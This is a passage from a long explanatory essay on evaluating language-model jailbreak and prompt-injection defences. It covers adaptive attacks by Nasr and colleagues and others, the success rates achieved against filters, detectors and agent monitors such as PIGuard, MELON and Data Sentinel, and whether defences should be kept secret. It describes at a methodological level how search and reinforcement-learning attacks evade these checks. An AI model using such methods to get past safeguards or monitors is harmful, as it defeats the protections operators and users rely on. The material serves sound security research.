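Chao and colleagues say that a proper test of a defence like theirs needs attacks tailored to it. But the defence scores in their paper come from transferred prompts. They collected the prompts that had worked on each model without a defence and sent them again with the defence switched on. They call this possibly the simplest type of evaluation and hope that others will write adaptive attacks against the defences.

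### What authors mean by "adaptive"

Two papers from 2026 report in their abstracts that a new defence withstands adaptive attacks. They tested quite different attackers.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, present a detector called MTK. At each layer of the model, MTK measures how close a prompt's activations are to those of known harmless prompts, and it flags the prompt if the pattern across layers is unusual. Their adaptive attacker has white-box access to both the model and the detector. They added a second goal, evading the detector, to a generic search algorithm, and wrote that goal separately for MTK and for each of four older detectors.

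Against the older detectors, the attack drew a harmful answer and escaped detection in an average of 60% of cases on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. Against MTK, it did so in 17% of cases on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna. MTK caught 76% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, the figure given in the abstract.

This is a serious test by the standards of the field, but the attack on MTK may not be the best one possible. MTK works with rankings, which have no gradient to follow, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had to aim their search at an approximation of the detector. Spoiled gradients misled the researchers who built the image defences in 2018. The MTK team also set the balance between the attack's two goals by choosing whatever drew the most harmful answers from the model, whereas a real attacker would choose whatever drew the most harmful answers without being caught.

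The other paper, *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), presents a guardrail of the same name that asks a language model to grade each request from 0 to 100, once for harmfulness and once for harmlessness, and combines the two grades. Most of the paper's adaptive tests use three published attack algorithms that repeatedly rewrite a prompt in response to what the model and the guardrail return. This set-up comes from *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails. The feedback fits the prompts to SelfGrader, but the algorithms are the same ones an attacker would run against any guardrail, and they make no use of how SelfGrader works.

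Zhang, Hu and colleagues call one further attack "guardrail-adaptive". It is an existing random search for wordings that get a request past the guardrail. It is closer to a tailored attack because it targets the guardrail's decision as well as the model's answer. Its ASR was 0% against SelfGrader and 5.7% against the older filter Llama Guard.

Athalye and colleagues (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence is complete and uses knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version. The attack on MTK fits this definition, but the three feedback-driven algorithms do not, although they are a far more demanding test than 20 fixed prompts. Another survey with the short title *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes black-box attackers as adapting when they revise prompts in response to refusals.

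It is hard to tell how common each kind of test is. Nasr and colleagues write that most defences no longer face strong adaptive attacks, and they cite as examples eight works that relied on fixed prompts and three that ran generic search algorithms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare MTK with 19 earlier detectors, rate 15 of them on adaptive attacks, and credit only three with handling such attacks. That rating covers how well the detectors hold up, not how they were tested, so it doesn't provide figures comparable to those that Tramèr and colleagues gave for image defences.

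### Why tailored attacks are rare

Most attacks are not adaptive partly because text is harder to search than images. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and use the gradient to see whether that helps. Text is made of separate tokens with no intermediate values, and Nasr and colleagues note that a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour sharply and unpredictably. GCG, the best-known white-box search, uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find one string of about 20 tokens. In JailbreakBench, it used that many for every request and succeeded on 80% of them with Vicuna but only 3% with Llama 2. A researcher who has to repeat such a search for each request, model and version of a defence soon cuts the number of queries. Xu and colleagues also list computing and API costs among the obstacles to thorough testing.

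People are often better than algorithms at finding jailbreaks. With image classifiers, algorithms were better. A program using little compute could find alterations that no person would have thought of, so researchers got used to testing defences by running code. Nasr and colleagues think the field carried that habit over to language models, where it works much less well. Skilled human attackers still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss, but they are expensive to hire in large numbers, and some are much better than others.

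An attack's query count can understate the human work behind it. The strongest attack in JailbreakBench combines random search with a prompt template that people had refined by hand, and it succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries. That average excludes the queries its inventors had already used to prepare the template and a good starting point for the search.

Expense can't be the whole explanation, because Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences with familiar tools. Another reason is that authors have to attack their own work. Carlini and colleagues observe that someone who has spent months building a defence easily comes to believe in it, especially once the standard attacks have failed. The author then has to try as hard as possible to break it, even though a successful attack may leave them with nothing to publish. Benchmarks do little to correct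 this, because a ranking is easiest to read when every defence has faced the same attacks.

### Why a low score may only show a weak attack

The number a developer wants is the success rate of the best attack that anyone could mount. Write D for the defence, B for the attack budget and ASR(a, D) for the success rate of attack a against D. The worst case is then

ASR\*(D, B) = the maximum of ASR(a, D) over all attacks a that cost no more than B.

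The attacker in this formula chooses attack a after seeing defence D, and may choose a different attack for each defence. In a static test, the attack comes first, and the defender can build the defence with that attack in mind. A filter that blocks exactly the prompts on a published list cuts the attack success rate on that list to 0% but barely lowers ASR\*.

The chemistry filter's 70% was only a lower bound on this worst case, and the same holds for any measured ASR:

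ASR(a, D) ≤ ASR\*(D, B) for every attack a within the budget.

Wang and colleagues define the attacker's goal in much the same way, as maximising the probability of a harmful answer over all possible prompts. But like everyone else, they measure ASR only for the attacks they chose to run.

The difference can be very large. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, in front of Llama 2. None of the four attacks was adapted to the filter:

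| Type of attack | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model rewrites the request | 0% | 0% |
| Popular hand-written template | 0% | 0% |
| White-box search (GCG) | 3% | 1% |
| Hand-refined template with random search | 90% | 73% |

A researcher who had run only the first three attacks could have reported that the filtered model had an ASR of at most 1%. The fourth attack shows that the worst case is at least 73%. The first three had hardly worked on the unfiltered model either, so their low scores are almost no evidence that the filter works.

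A high ASR on a static test is therefore much more informative than a low one. The test can show with little effort that a defence fails, but a defence that passes could still have a worst-case ASR of anything up to 100%.

Testing more requests does not close this gap. The reminder let through 2 prompts out of 20, but because of sampling error, the true rate for prompts of that kind could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Testing 2,000 such prompts would narrow that range to a few percentage points, but would still measure only prompts of that kind. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would deliberately search for inputs that trigger it.

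Running more kinds of attack does help, particularly if the tester combines their results request by request. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 requests. If they succeed on different ones, an attacker who can run both succeeds on all 100, although each attack alone scores 50%. Athalye and his co-authors therefore recommend reporting the combined figure. For that figure, the attacker's budget has to cover both attacks.

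The inequality also assumes a reliable judge. *Systematic Evaluation* reports that its rule-based judge recognised refusals only when they contained straight apostrophes. At least 80 of the 472 successes the judge counted were refusals with curly apostrophes. Such an error can push a measured ASR above the true worst case.

A weak attack can even make the worse of two defences score higher. One 2018 image defence combined training on adversarial examples with a recoding of the pixels that disrupted the gradient. Its authors reported 80% accuracy under attack, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and his co-authors then attacked the combination with a method that accounted for the recoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adding the recoding had made the classifier easier to fool, because it weakened the attack used to generate the training examples.

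## What happens to published scores when the attacker adapts?

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, adapting the attack to each one. The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped to break the image defences. Most of the twelve defences had published attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests most of the rates were above 90%. The study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

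### Four kinds of attack

The team tuned existing attack methods rather than inventing a new kind, gave them plenty of computing power, and picked for each defence the method they thought most likely to break it. Every method repeats a cycle of making an attempt, checking how well it did, and using the result to make a better one. The methods differ in who or what writes the attempts and in what feedback the writer gets.

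The first method follows gradients and needs white-box access. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence and consider it unreliable for text.

The second, reinforcement learning, trains a language model to write the attempts by rewarding it for the ones that work. The model gets five tries in each of 32 sessions per case, and after each try it sees the defended system's output and a score. It also receives the method section of the paper that introduced the defence. For jailbreak defences, the score depends partly on the probability the defended model assigns to a harmful answer, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see.

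The third method is an evolutionary search. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, another grades the results from 1 to 10, and the best attempts go into the next round. The search uses up to 800 queries per case. Against filters, it also receives the filter's confidence score.

The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions, and they learned at once whether an attempt had succeeded. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants that a defence might be running. Participants therefore adapted through feedback alone and knew less about the system than an attacker would under Kerckhoffs's principle.

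### Results for the twelve defences

The table gives the highest rate any automated attack reached against ten of the defences, on any model tested. The other two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on hiding something from the attacker, and also failed.

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | System prompt tuned against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Extra training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
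| StruQ | Extra training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Extra training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Prompt injection | 100% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
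| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |

MetaSecAlign is a typical case. Its developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email to carry out office tasks while reading material that contains hostile instructions. The 2% was for the fixed attack that comes with the benchmark, whereas the evolutionary search reached 96%.

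Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are jailbreak defences, and the contest covered neither, so the study's direct evidence about jailbreaks comes from automated attacks on those two defences, using requests from HarmBench. The filters were trained on examples of both jailbreaks and injections, but the team tested them only on injections. Success also means different things in different rows. Against StruQ, it meant making the model print a chosen phrase, which is less than getting an agent to send someone's files to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring, and they warn against comparing percentages across defences.

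Nasr and colleagues chose twelve well-known defences that covered a range of techniques. These were not a random sample, so "twelve out of twelve" is not an estimate of how many defences in general would fail.

### What the same attacks do without a defence

A rise from 2% to 96% shows that the old score was wrong. It doesn't show how much the defence helps, because the adaptive attack would also do better than the fixed one against a model with no defence at all. Nasr and colleagues ran both attacks on undefended models too. These are their results for six of the defences on two models:

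| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

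The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the zeros in that column are not evidence that any defence works.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 28% of the time with the defence and 30% without it. The adaptive search raised those rates to 99% and 100%. PIGuard did more against the adaptive search, cutting its success rate from 100% to 71% on Gemini and from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini. The cases that still succeeded on Gemini took a median of 46 queries, compared with 13 without a defence. MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, likewise raised the median from 14 queries to 37 but barely lowered the success rate.

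PIGuard's protection reduced the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Every filter except PromptGuard made the model much less useful, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that even the small gains in protection would remain after tuning the filters to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The differences on GPT-5 Mini warrant some caution because the search ran once on each of the 80 test cases. Nasr and colleagues report that results vary a lot from run to run, and they expect a larger budget to raise the rates on GPT-5 Mini too.

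### People against the automated search

The contest and the search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the human participants, counted together, succeeded in all 29.

This comparison favours the humans, because up to a few hundred people worked on each case and one success by anyone was enough, while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The collective figure is still the relevant one for a developer who wants to know the worst case, because a deployed system also faces many attackers. If the team had relied on the search alone, nine of the 29 cases would have looked secure.

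Success rates per submission are much harder to interpret. For each of five defences, the organisers ran one task with the defence and the same task without it. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. For most models, success rates were also higher with PromptGuard and Protect AI than without them. The defences probably did not help the attackers. The average success rate depends on the participants as much as on the defence, because they chose where to spend their effort, differed greatly in skill, and may have reused prompts that had worked in the other version of the task.

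### Later tests of jailbreak defences

Two studies from 2026 add to the thin evidence on jailbreaks. The first concerns JBShield, a detector that raises an alarm only if it finds signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak in a model's activations. Its developers had reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B against attacks they had adapted to the detector, but they gave few details of those attacks.

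Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built their own attacks with white-box access to both the model and the detector, and tested them on 100 requests from HarmBench. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse had a 6% success rate, because the detector caught nearly everything. An attack aimed only at the detector reached 50%, and one that pursued both goals reached 53.4%. JBShield also has a second stage that alters the activations of suspicious prompts. With that stage switched on, the success rate was 30.7%.

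These percentages leave out the requests for which the search produced no candidate. Over all 100 requests, the attack succeeded on 47 against the detector and 27 against the full system. Recalibrating the detector with different amounts of data did not help, and after one recalibration the attack succeeded on 59.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement, RTV, which flags any prompt whose pattern across several layers of the model resembles neither ordinary harmless prompts nor ordinary harmful ones. RTV caught all 164 prompts produced by their attack on JBShield. When they attacked RTV with full knowledge of it, their best attempt reached a 7% success rate and took 13 times as many search steps.

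The 7% is probably not RTV's worst case. In tests with nine standard attacks, RTV missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, a generic method in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. JBShield missed only 23%. A prompt that a detector misses does not always get a harmful answer, so 42% is not an ASR. But an attacker who knew these results would start with PAIR, not the tailored attack. The tailored attack also used most of its 600-step budget on average, so a bigger budget might have raised its success rate.

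The second study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), tested seven defences around the older model Vicuna, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The main attack was an evolutionary search that took account of each defence, and it succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model. A guard model, a language model that filters inputs and outputs, cut that to 3%. A defence that scrambles copies of the prompt and takes a vote cut it to 65%. The other five defences made no detectable difference.

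One of those five was a detector that had performed very well before the attack. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it could tell which was which 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that the search had optimized to evade it.

The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. The guard let through 19% under a second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, even though this method had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a defence's strength depends jointly on the defence, the attacker and the model. All seven defences combined refused 83% of harmless requests, which made the combination hardly usable.

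### Learning from refusals

An attacker can raise its success rate by making more attempts or better-informed ones. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tried to separate the two effects. Their benchmark tests models rather than published defences, using 21 scenarios, mostly about prompt injection and leaked data. In each contest, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers all earlier rounds, but the defender starts afresh each time. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, for 945 contests in all.

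The attack success rate is between 0% and 1% in the first round, depending on the defending model. Over all 15 rounds it is between 7.9% and 16.8%, and it was still rising when the contests stopped. (Jain and colleagues gave the 15-round range as 8.3% to 19.0% for the ICML 2026 conference.) Part of the increase after the first round occurs because the researchers had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed over several rounds.

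A control experiment in three scenarios gives better evidence. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker without that history also had 15 attempts but won no contests. In these scenarios, the gain came from learning rather than repetition.

Jain and colleagues also recorded 62 successful contests and replayed the attacker's messages unchanged. The replays worked 67% of the time against the same model and 12% of the time against the other two models. Static tests rely on such transferred prompts, so they can miss many weaknesses.

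Scores also depend on how much the attacker learns from each attempt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompt injection defences, including PIGuard, the filter that had done best in the 2025 study. The tests covered five models and used a black-box attacker that did not know which defence it faced. It had six rounds to improve an injection and learned only how often each version had worked. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attacker got past it in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

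Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% attack success rate against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 800 queries and the filter's confidence score as feedback. The tests used different models, so the attackers alone don't explain the gap. Still, someone looking up the attack success rate against PIGuard could find 0%, 4.6%, 28% or 71%, all correctly measured.

### Defences that held up

Some of the defences most likely to survive were missing from the twelve. In a plan-then-execute defence, an agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so an instruction hidden in that material can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these defences out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that such defences suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful.

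Progent similarly has a language model write rules for what the current task allows, and an ordinary program outside the agent checks every action against them. Even if an attacker convinces the agent to send the files, the program blocks the message unless the rules permit it.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent in June 2026 with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. They ran AgentDojo's fixed attack and one of their own, which aimed to trick the rule-writing model into permitting the hostile action. They repeated everything three times and averaged the results:

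| Application | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (office chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed one should make a reader suspicious, because the attacker could have used the fixed one instead. Picking the better attack for each application would already give a mean of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to look harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. They say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

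The attack was also a single hand-written template that nobody revised in response to results. The Workspace tasks could not be used to distinguish good defences from bad, because the agent ignored the injections there anyway. Narisetty and colleagues did not run their adaptive attack on the undefended agent, which would have shown whether it worked at all. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds tools of this kind.

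*RATION* (2026) tested another access control for agents, and there too a fixed attack written with knowledge of the defence did worse than the benchmark's static attack. The paper then tested two attacks that revised themselves over up to 200 runs per task, and some of those succeeded.

Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence that Progent itself deserves some of the credit. On GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent. Four earlier adaptive attacks with the same budget succeeded at most 5.1% of the time. Most attacks also failed against two other defences, CaMeL and ROPE, which track where each piece of data came from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. Several of ROPE's developers also worked on this test.

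Rephrasing an instruction can get it past a filter but doesn't help against a rule about actions, so there is reason to expect defences based on such rules to hold. But Ma and colleagues gave their attacker only six rounds and no knowledge of the defence, and Kerckhoffs's standard would require an attacker who knows how the defence works.

These defences also make agents less useful. In the Progent test with Qwen, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45% without Progent, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Without an attack, Ma and colleagues measured a loss in usefulness of at most 7 percentage points for Progent and ROPE. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

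None of this carries over easily to jailbreaks. A rule about actions works because obeying the hostile instruction means taking an action that the user never requested. In a jailbreak, the user wants the harmful answer and the harm comes from the text itself, so there may be no forbidden action to block.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the company Swept AI in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract three secrets hidden in a system prompt. Defences that relied on the model to protect itself all broke within 300 rounds. An output filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring program also looked for leaks by matching text, so it would have missed many of the leaks that the filter missed. The filter also had an easier job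 than a jailbreak filter, because its designers knew exactly which words it had to block.

In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, even adding one paragraph to the defender's instructions helped against some attacks. The paragraph told the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the main document. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26% against an attacker that adapted throughout. In two scenarios that relied on forged authority, successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none, but in a scenario about leaking a previous user's password, they stayed at 18 in 45.

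### Are the defences worthless, or only their scores?

Several of the twelve defences gave little protection against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left Gemini almost as exposed as before, and Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with and without them. Other defences still stopped some attacks, even though their published scores were badly wrong. PIGuard stopped more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks on Gemini, and the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test stopped most of the attacks it faced.

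*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model in favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across models and against every adaptation. This standard for defences is a fair test of the claim that a defence is secure, but a poor way to decide whether it is worth installing.

Nasr and colleagues think that filters are worth having because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose that 1,000 people attack an agent: 950 paste in a well-known prompt and 50 adapt. If each person succeeded at the rates measured for PIGuard on Gemini, 335 would succeed without the filter (30% of the 950 and all of the 50). With it, about 36 would succeed, all from the 50 who adapt. PIGuard would therefore prevent about nine in ten successful attacks, even though its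 adaptive ASR is 71%.

Whether that reduction is enough depends on the harm. A company worried about many small frauds would welcome it, if the company could accept an agent that completes about half as many tasks. But 36 successes are not much better than 335 if a single one could help someone make a weapon.

A better attack does not correct every misleading score. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit appeared or vanished depending on what text the testers let it read, with the attack, prompts and judge unchanged. Adapting the attack would not have exposed this dependence.

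The example of the 1,000 attackers also assumes that the careless ones don't improve. Once a skilled attacker publishes a prompt that beats the filter, the other 950 can paste it in. In Jain and colleagues' replays, a recorded attack worked again on the same model two times out of three. The filter's advantage against unskilled attackers therefore lasts only until someone publishes an attack that beats it, and the company can regain that advantage only by finding and blocking the attack.

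## What may a jailbreak defence keep secret?

A company can try to hinder attackers by not telling them how its filter works. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this, provided that security depends only on the key. Anyone judging whether a jailbreak defence relies on secrecy acceptably must first find something in it that could serve as a key.

### Four tests for a key

A good cipher key has four properties, and a secret in a jailbreak defence should have them too:

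1. It is hard to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, all equally likely.
2. It is cheap to change. Users draw new random bits and leave the rest of the system alone.
3. The system's behaviour does not reveal it, even to an attacker who chooses the queries.
4. The loss from a leak is known in advance. Someone who steals a key can read the messages encrypted with it, but no others.

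Here is how the likeliest candidates compare with a cipher key:

| Secret | Hard to guess? | Cheap to change? | Hidden from someone sending queries? | Loss from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Messages under that key |
| Hidden system prompt | Wording yes, gist no | Yes | No | Unknown without a test |
| Filter threshold | No | Only at a cost in false refusals | No | Unknown without a test |
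| Filter weights | Yes | No | Partly | Unknown without a test |
| Random changes to each prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | One message |
| Planted check phrase | Yes | Yes | Usually | Lasts until the phrase changes |

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. But the model reads that prompt along with every message, and its answers can reveal the contents, as they did in Swept AI's test. An attacker may not need the exact words, since she can assume that a safety prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

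A threshold is a much smaller secret. If a filter's scores have two decimal places, its threshold has about a hundred possible values, and seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. Moving the threshold also changes how many legitimate questions the filter blocks, as in the chemistry filter example.

A filter's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are impossible to guess. But replacing them means training a new filter, and an attacker doesn't need them if she has a good idea of what the filter blocks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders can closely imitate commercial filters by observing their responses. Of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, only Google's Model Armor was proprietary, and their search still beat it 90% of the time. They did so with access to the filter's confidence score, which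 a company can withhold.

Random changes to the prompt do far better on the four tests. The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of each prompt, alters characters at random in each and combines the model's answers. It makes new random choices for every message, so an attacker can't predict them and gains almost nothing from learning old ones. Even so, *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) cites adaptive attacks whose success rates were mostly above 95% against SmoothLLM and perplexity filters.

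The attacks work because the attacker doesn't need the secret. She needs a prompt that still works after most of the random changes, and she can look for one without knowing which changes the defence will make next. New random choices can even help her, because a prompt that fails once may succeed when she sends it again. In a good cipher, an attacker can do practically nothing without the key. So if attackers can succeed without knowing a jailbreak defence's secret, that secret doesn't work as a key, even if it passes all four tests.

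### Three defences with something to hide

Reš and colleagues' defence, AlcaTRAz, inserts punctuation marks into every prompt before the model reads it. Many jailbreaks depend on precise wording and layout, so small changes can make them fail, while an ordinary question usually stays readable. A genetic algorithm chose which marks to insert and where. It kept a population of 50 candidate rules, scored each one on 230 training prompts, and bred new candidates from the best for 105 generations.

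Reš and colleagues tested the winning rule on 33 open models with 22 types of attack. A judge scored each answer from 0 for no help to 10 for full compliance. The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. On ordinary questions, where a high score is good, the average score fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

Reš and colleagues distinguish three attackers: one who is unaware of the defence, one who knows there is a defence but not which rule it uses, and one who knows the rule and can optimise against it. They tested AlcaTRAz only against the first, using attacks fixed in advance, and claim no robustness against the third. AlcaTRAz was least effective against a random search, the kind of attack they say an adaptive attacker would be likely to use.

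If AlcaTRAz's rule served as its key, it would be hard to guess because there are a great many possible rules. But replacing it by repeating the original search would take about 1.2 million calls to the target model (50 × 105 × 230) and as many judgements. One rule also rewrites every message from every user, so everyone who probes the system gathers evidence about the same secret. Nobody has measured how much a leak would weaken the defence, and the paper includes a diagram of the learned rule.

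A rule drawn at random for each message would be much easier to replace. Reš and colleagues have not yet compared their learned rule with random insertions of the same amount of punctuation, so it isn't clear how much protection would be lost by switching to random rules. An attacker could still look for prompts that work under most rules, as she does against SmoothLLM.

Nasr and colleagues group together two defences against prompt injection, Data Sentinel and MELON, because both hide something from the attacker. Data Sentinel passes untrusted text to a separate detector model, along with a secret phrase and an instruction to repeat the phrase and ignore the text. If the detector doesn't repeat the phrase, the failure counts as a sign that instructions in the text diverted it. Data Sentinel's developers trained the detector to catch adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none.

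Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to write injections meant to pass the detector and switch the main model to a different task, for instance from judging the mood of a text to sorting spam. Every injection passed the detector, and the model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Making the phrase longer or changing it more often would not have helped, because an injection can pass without containing the phrase, as long as the detector can still repeat it.

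MELON protects agents by running them twice. During the first run, which is normal, it records every action the agent takes with its tools. For the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless dummy task, which it keeps secret and which asks the agent to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent repeats an action from the first run, the material must have prompted it, not the user, so MELON reports an injection.

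Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. The search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that MELON's comparison missed. It succeeded 95% of the time when given full details of MELON's paper and implementation.

### What the two MELON figures measure

The difference of 19 percentage points measures the fourth property, the loss from a leak. It compares the same search on the same model before and after someone reveals everything about the defence. Secrecy can look minor or important depending on whether one counts the attacker's successes or its failures. Keeping the defence secret lowered the success rate by a fifth, from 95% to 76%, but revealing it lowered the failure rate by almost four fifths, from 24% to 5%.

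MELON failed even while its workings were hidden, as the uninformed attack succeeded 76% of the time. Knowing how MELON worked could therefore add at most 24 percentage points, which makes it hard to judge the value of secrecy in general from this one pair of figures. A leak could do far more damage to a defence that stops nearly all uninformed attacks.

The uninformed attacker could also learn about the defence from the results of up to 800 queries per case. If a company closed accounts after ten failed attempts, an attacker would learn much less by trial and error, and a description of the defence would probably help more. Because of sampling error, the true difference could also lie anywhere between roughly 9 and 29 points if each figure came from 80 cases, as in the team's runs on GPT-5 Mini.

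The comparison also leaves out the attacker Kerckhoffs had in mind, who knows how MELON works but not which dummy task it uses. The informed attacker in this test knew both. If an attacker who knew only the design had matched the informed attacker's 95% success rate, the dummy task would be useless as a key. If she had succeeded 76% of the time, like the uninformed attacker, the company could publish the design and hide only the dummy task, which it can easily change. A test of secrecy therefore needs at least three conditions, in which the attacker knows neither, only the design, or both, and it should repeat them with different budgets.

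### Should a company publish its defences?

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) examines what AI developers can learn from computer security, where most experts favour openness. The paper acknowledges that secrecy can help, because an attacker facing a well-built system has more work to do if she must first find out how it works. Companies also regard their methods as trade secrets, and argue that they would invest less in developing them if competitors could copy the results.

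Hall and colleagues describe several differences between AI and other systems that need to be secure, one of which makes the case for secrecy stronger than it is in cryptography. AI systems often optimise a measurable stand-in for what their designers want, and people who know the measure can game it. A filter's score, for example, stands in for the harmfulness of a message, and an attacker who knows what lowers the score can lower it without making the message less harmful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because its details are public. A cryptographer would call such a system badly designed, but someone building a filter may have no better design available.

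Another difference is that an AI system's behaviour depends on its training data, so a description of its design reveals only part of how it works. "Publishing the filter" might mean releasing a description, the weights or the training examples. The examples would reveal the most about what the filter had learned to recognise, but they may include private material or material the company has no right to share.

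Hall and colleagues also mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity than with computer security, because flaws in both are hard to fix. Software companies can usually repair a flaw soon after a researcher reports it, and researchers normally tell the company before they tell the public. If nobody knows how to repair a flaw, waiting does not make publication safer.

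However, a secret design can leak, and it is hard to replace afterwards. Kerckhoffs made this complaint about the army's code dictionary, and the many people who build and maintain a filter likewise know its design. Secrecy can also create false confidence, because customers can't tell a strong hidden filter from a weak one, and a filter's flaws exist even if nobody has described them. On trade secrets, Hall and colleagues observe that security has become much more open over the decades despite similar objections, and that the industry doesn't seem to have suffered greatly.

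Secrecy may also deter people who would report flaws. According to Hall and colleagues, the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find vulnerabilities, and developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Criminals have no reason to obey such terms. However, Hall and colleagues also cite the security researcher Bruce Schneier's warning that openness helps only if people study the system and its developers fix flaws promptly.

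### A model of honest and dishonest hackers

Sunoo Park, one of the three New York University researchers, and In-Uck Park of the University of Bristol have turned the argument about honest testers into mathematics. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask who is likely to find a system's flaws first, people who will report them or people who will exploit them. Their simplest model has two hackers and two systems:

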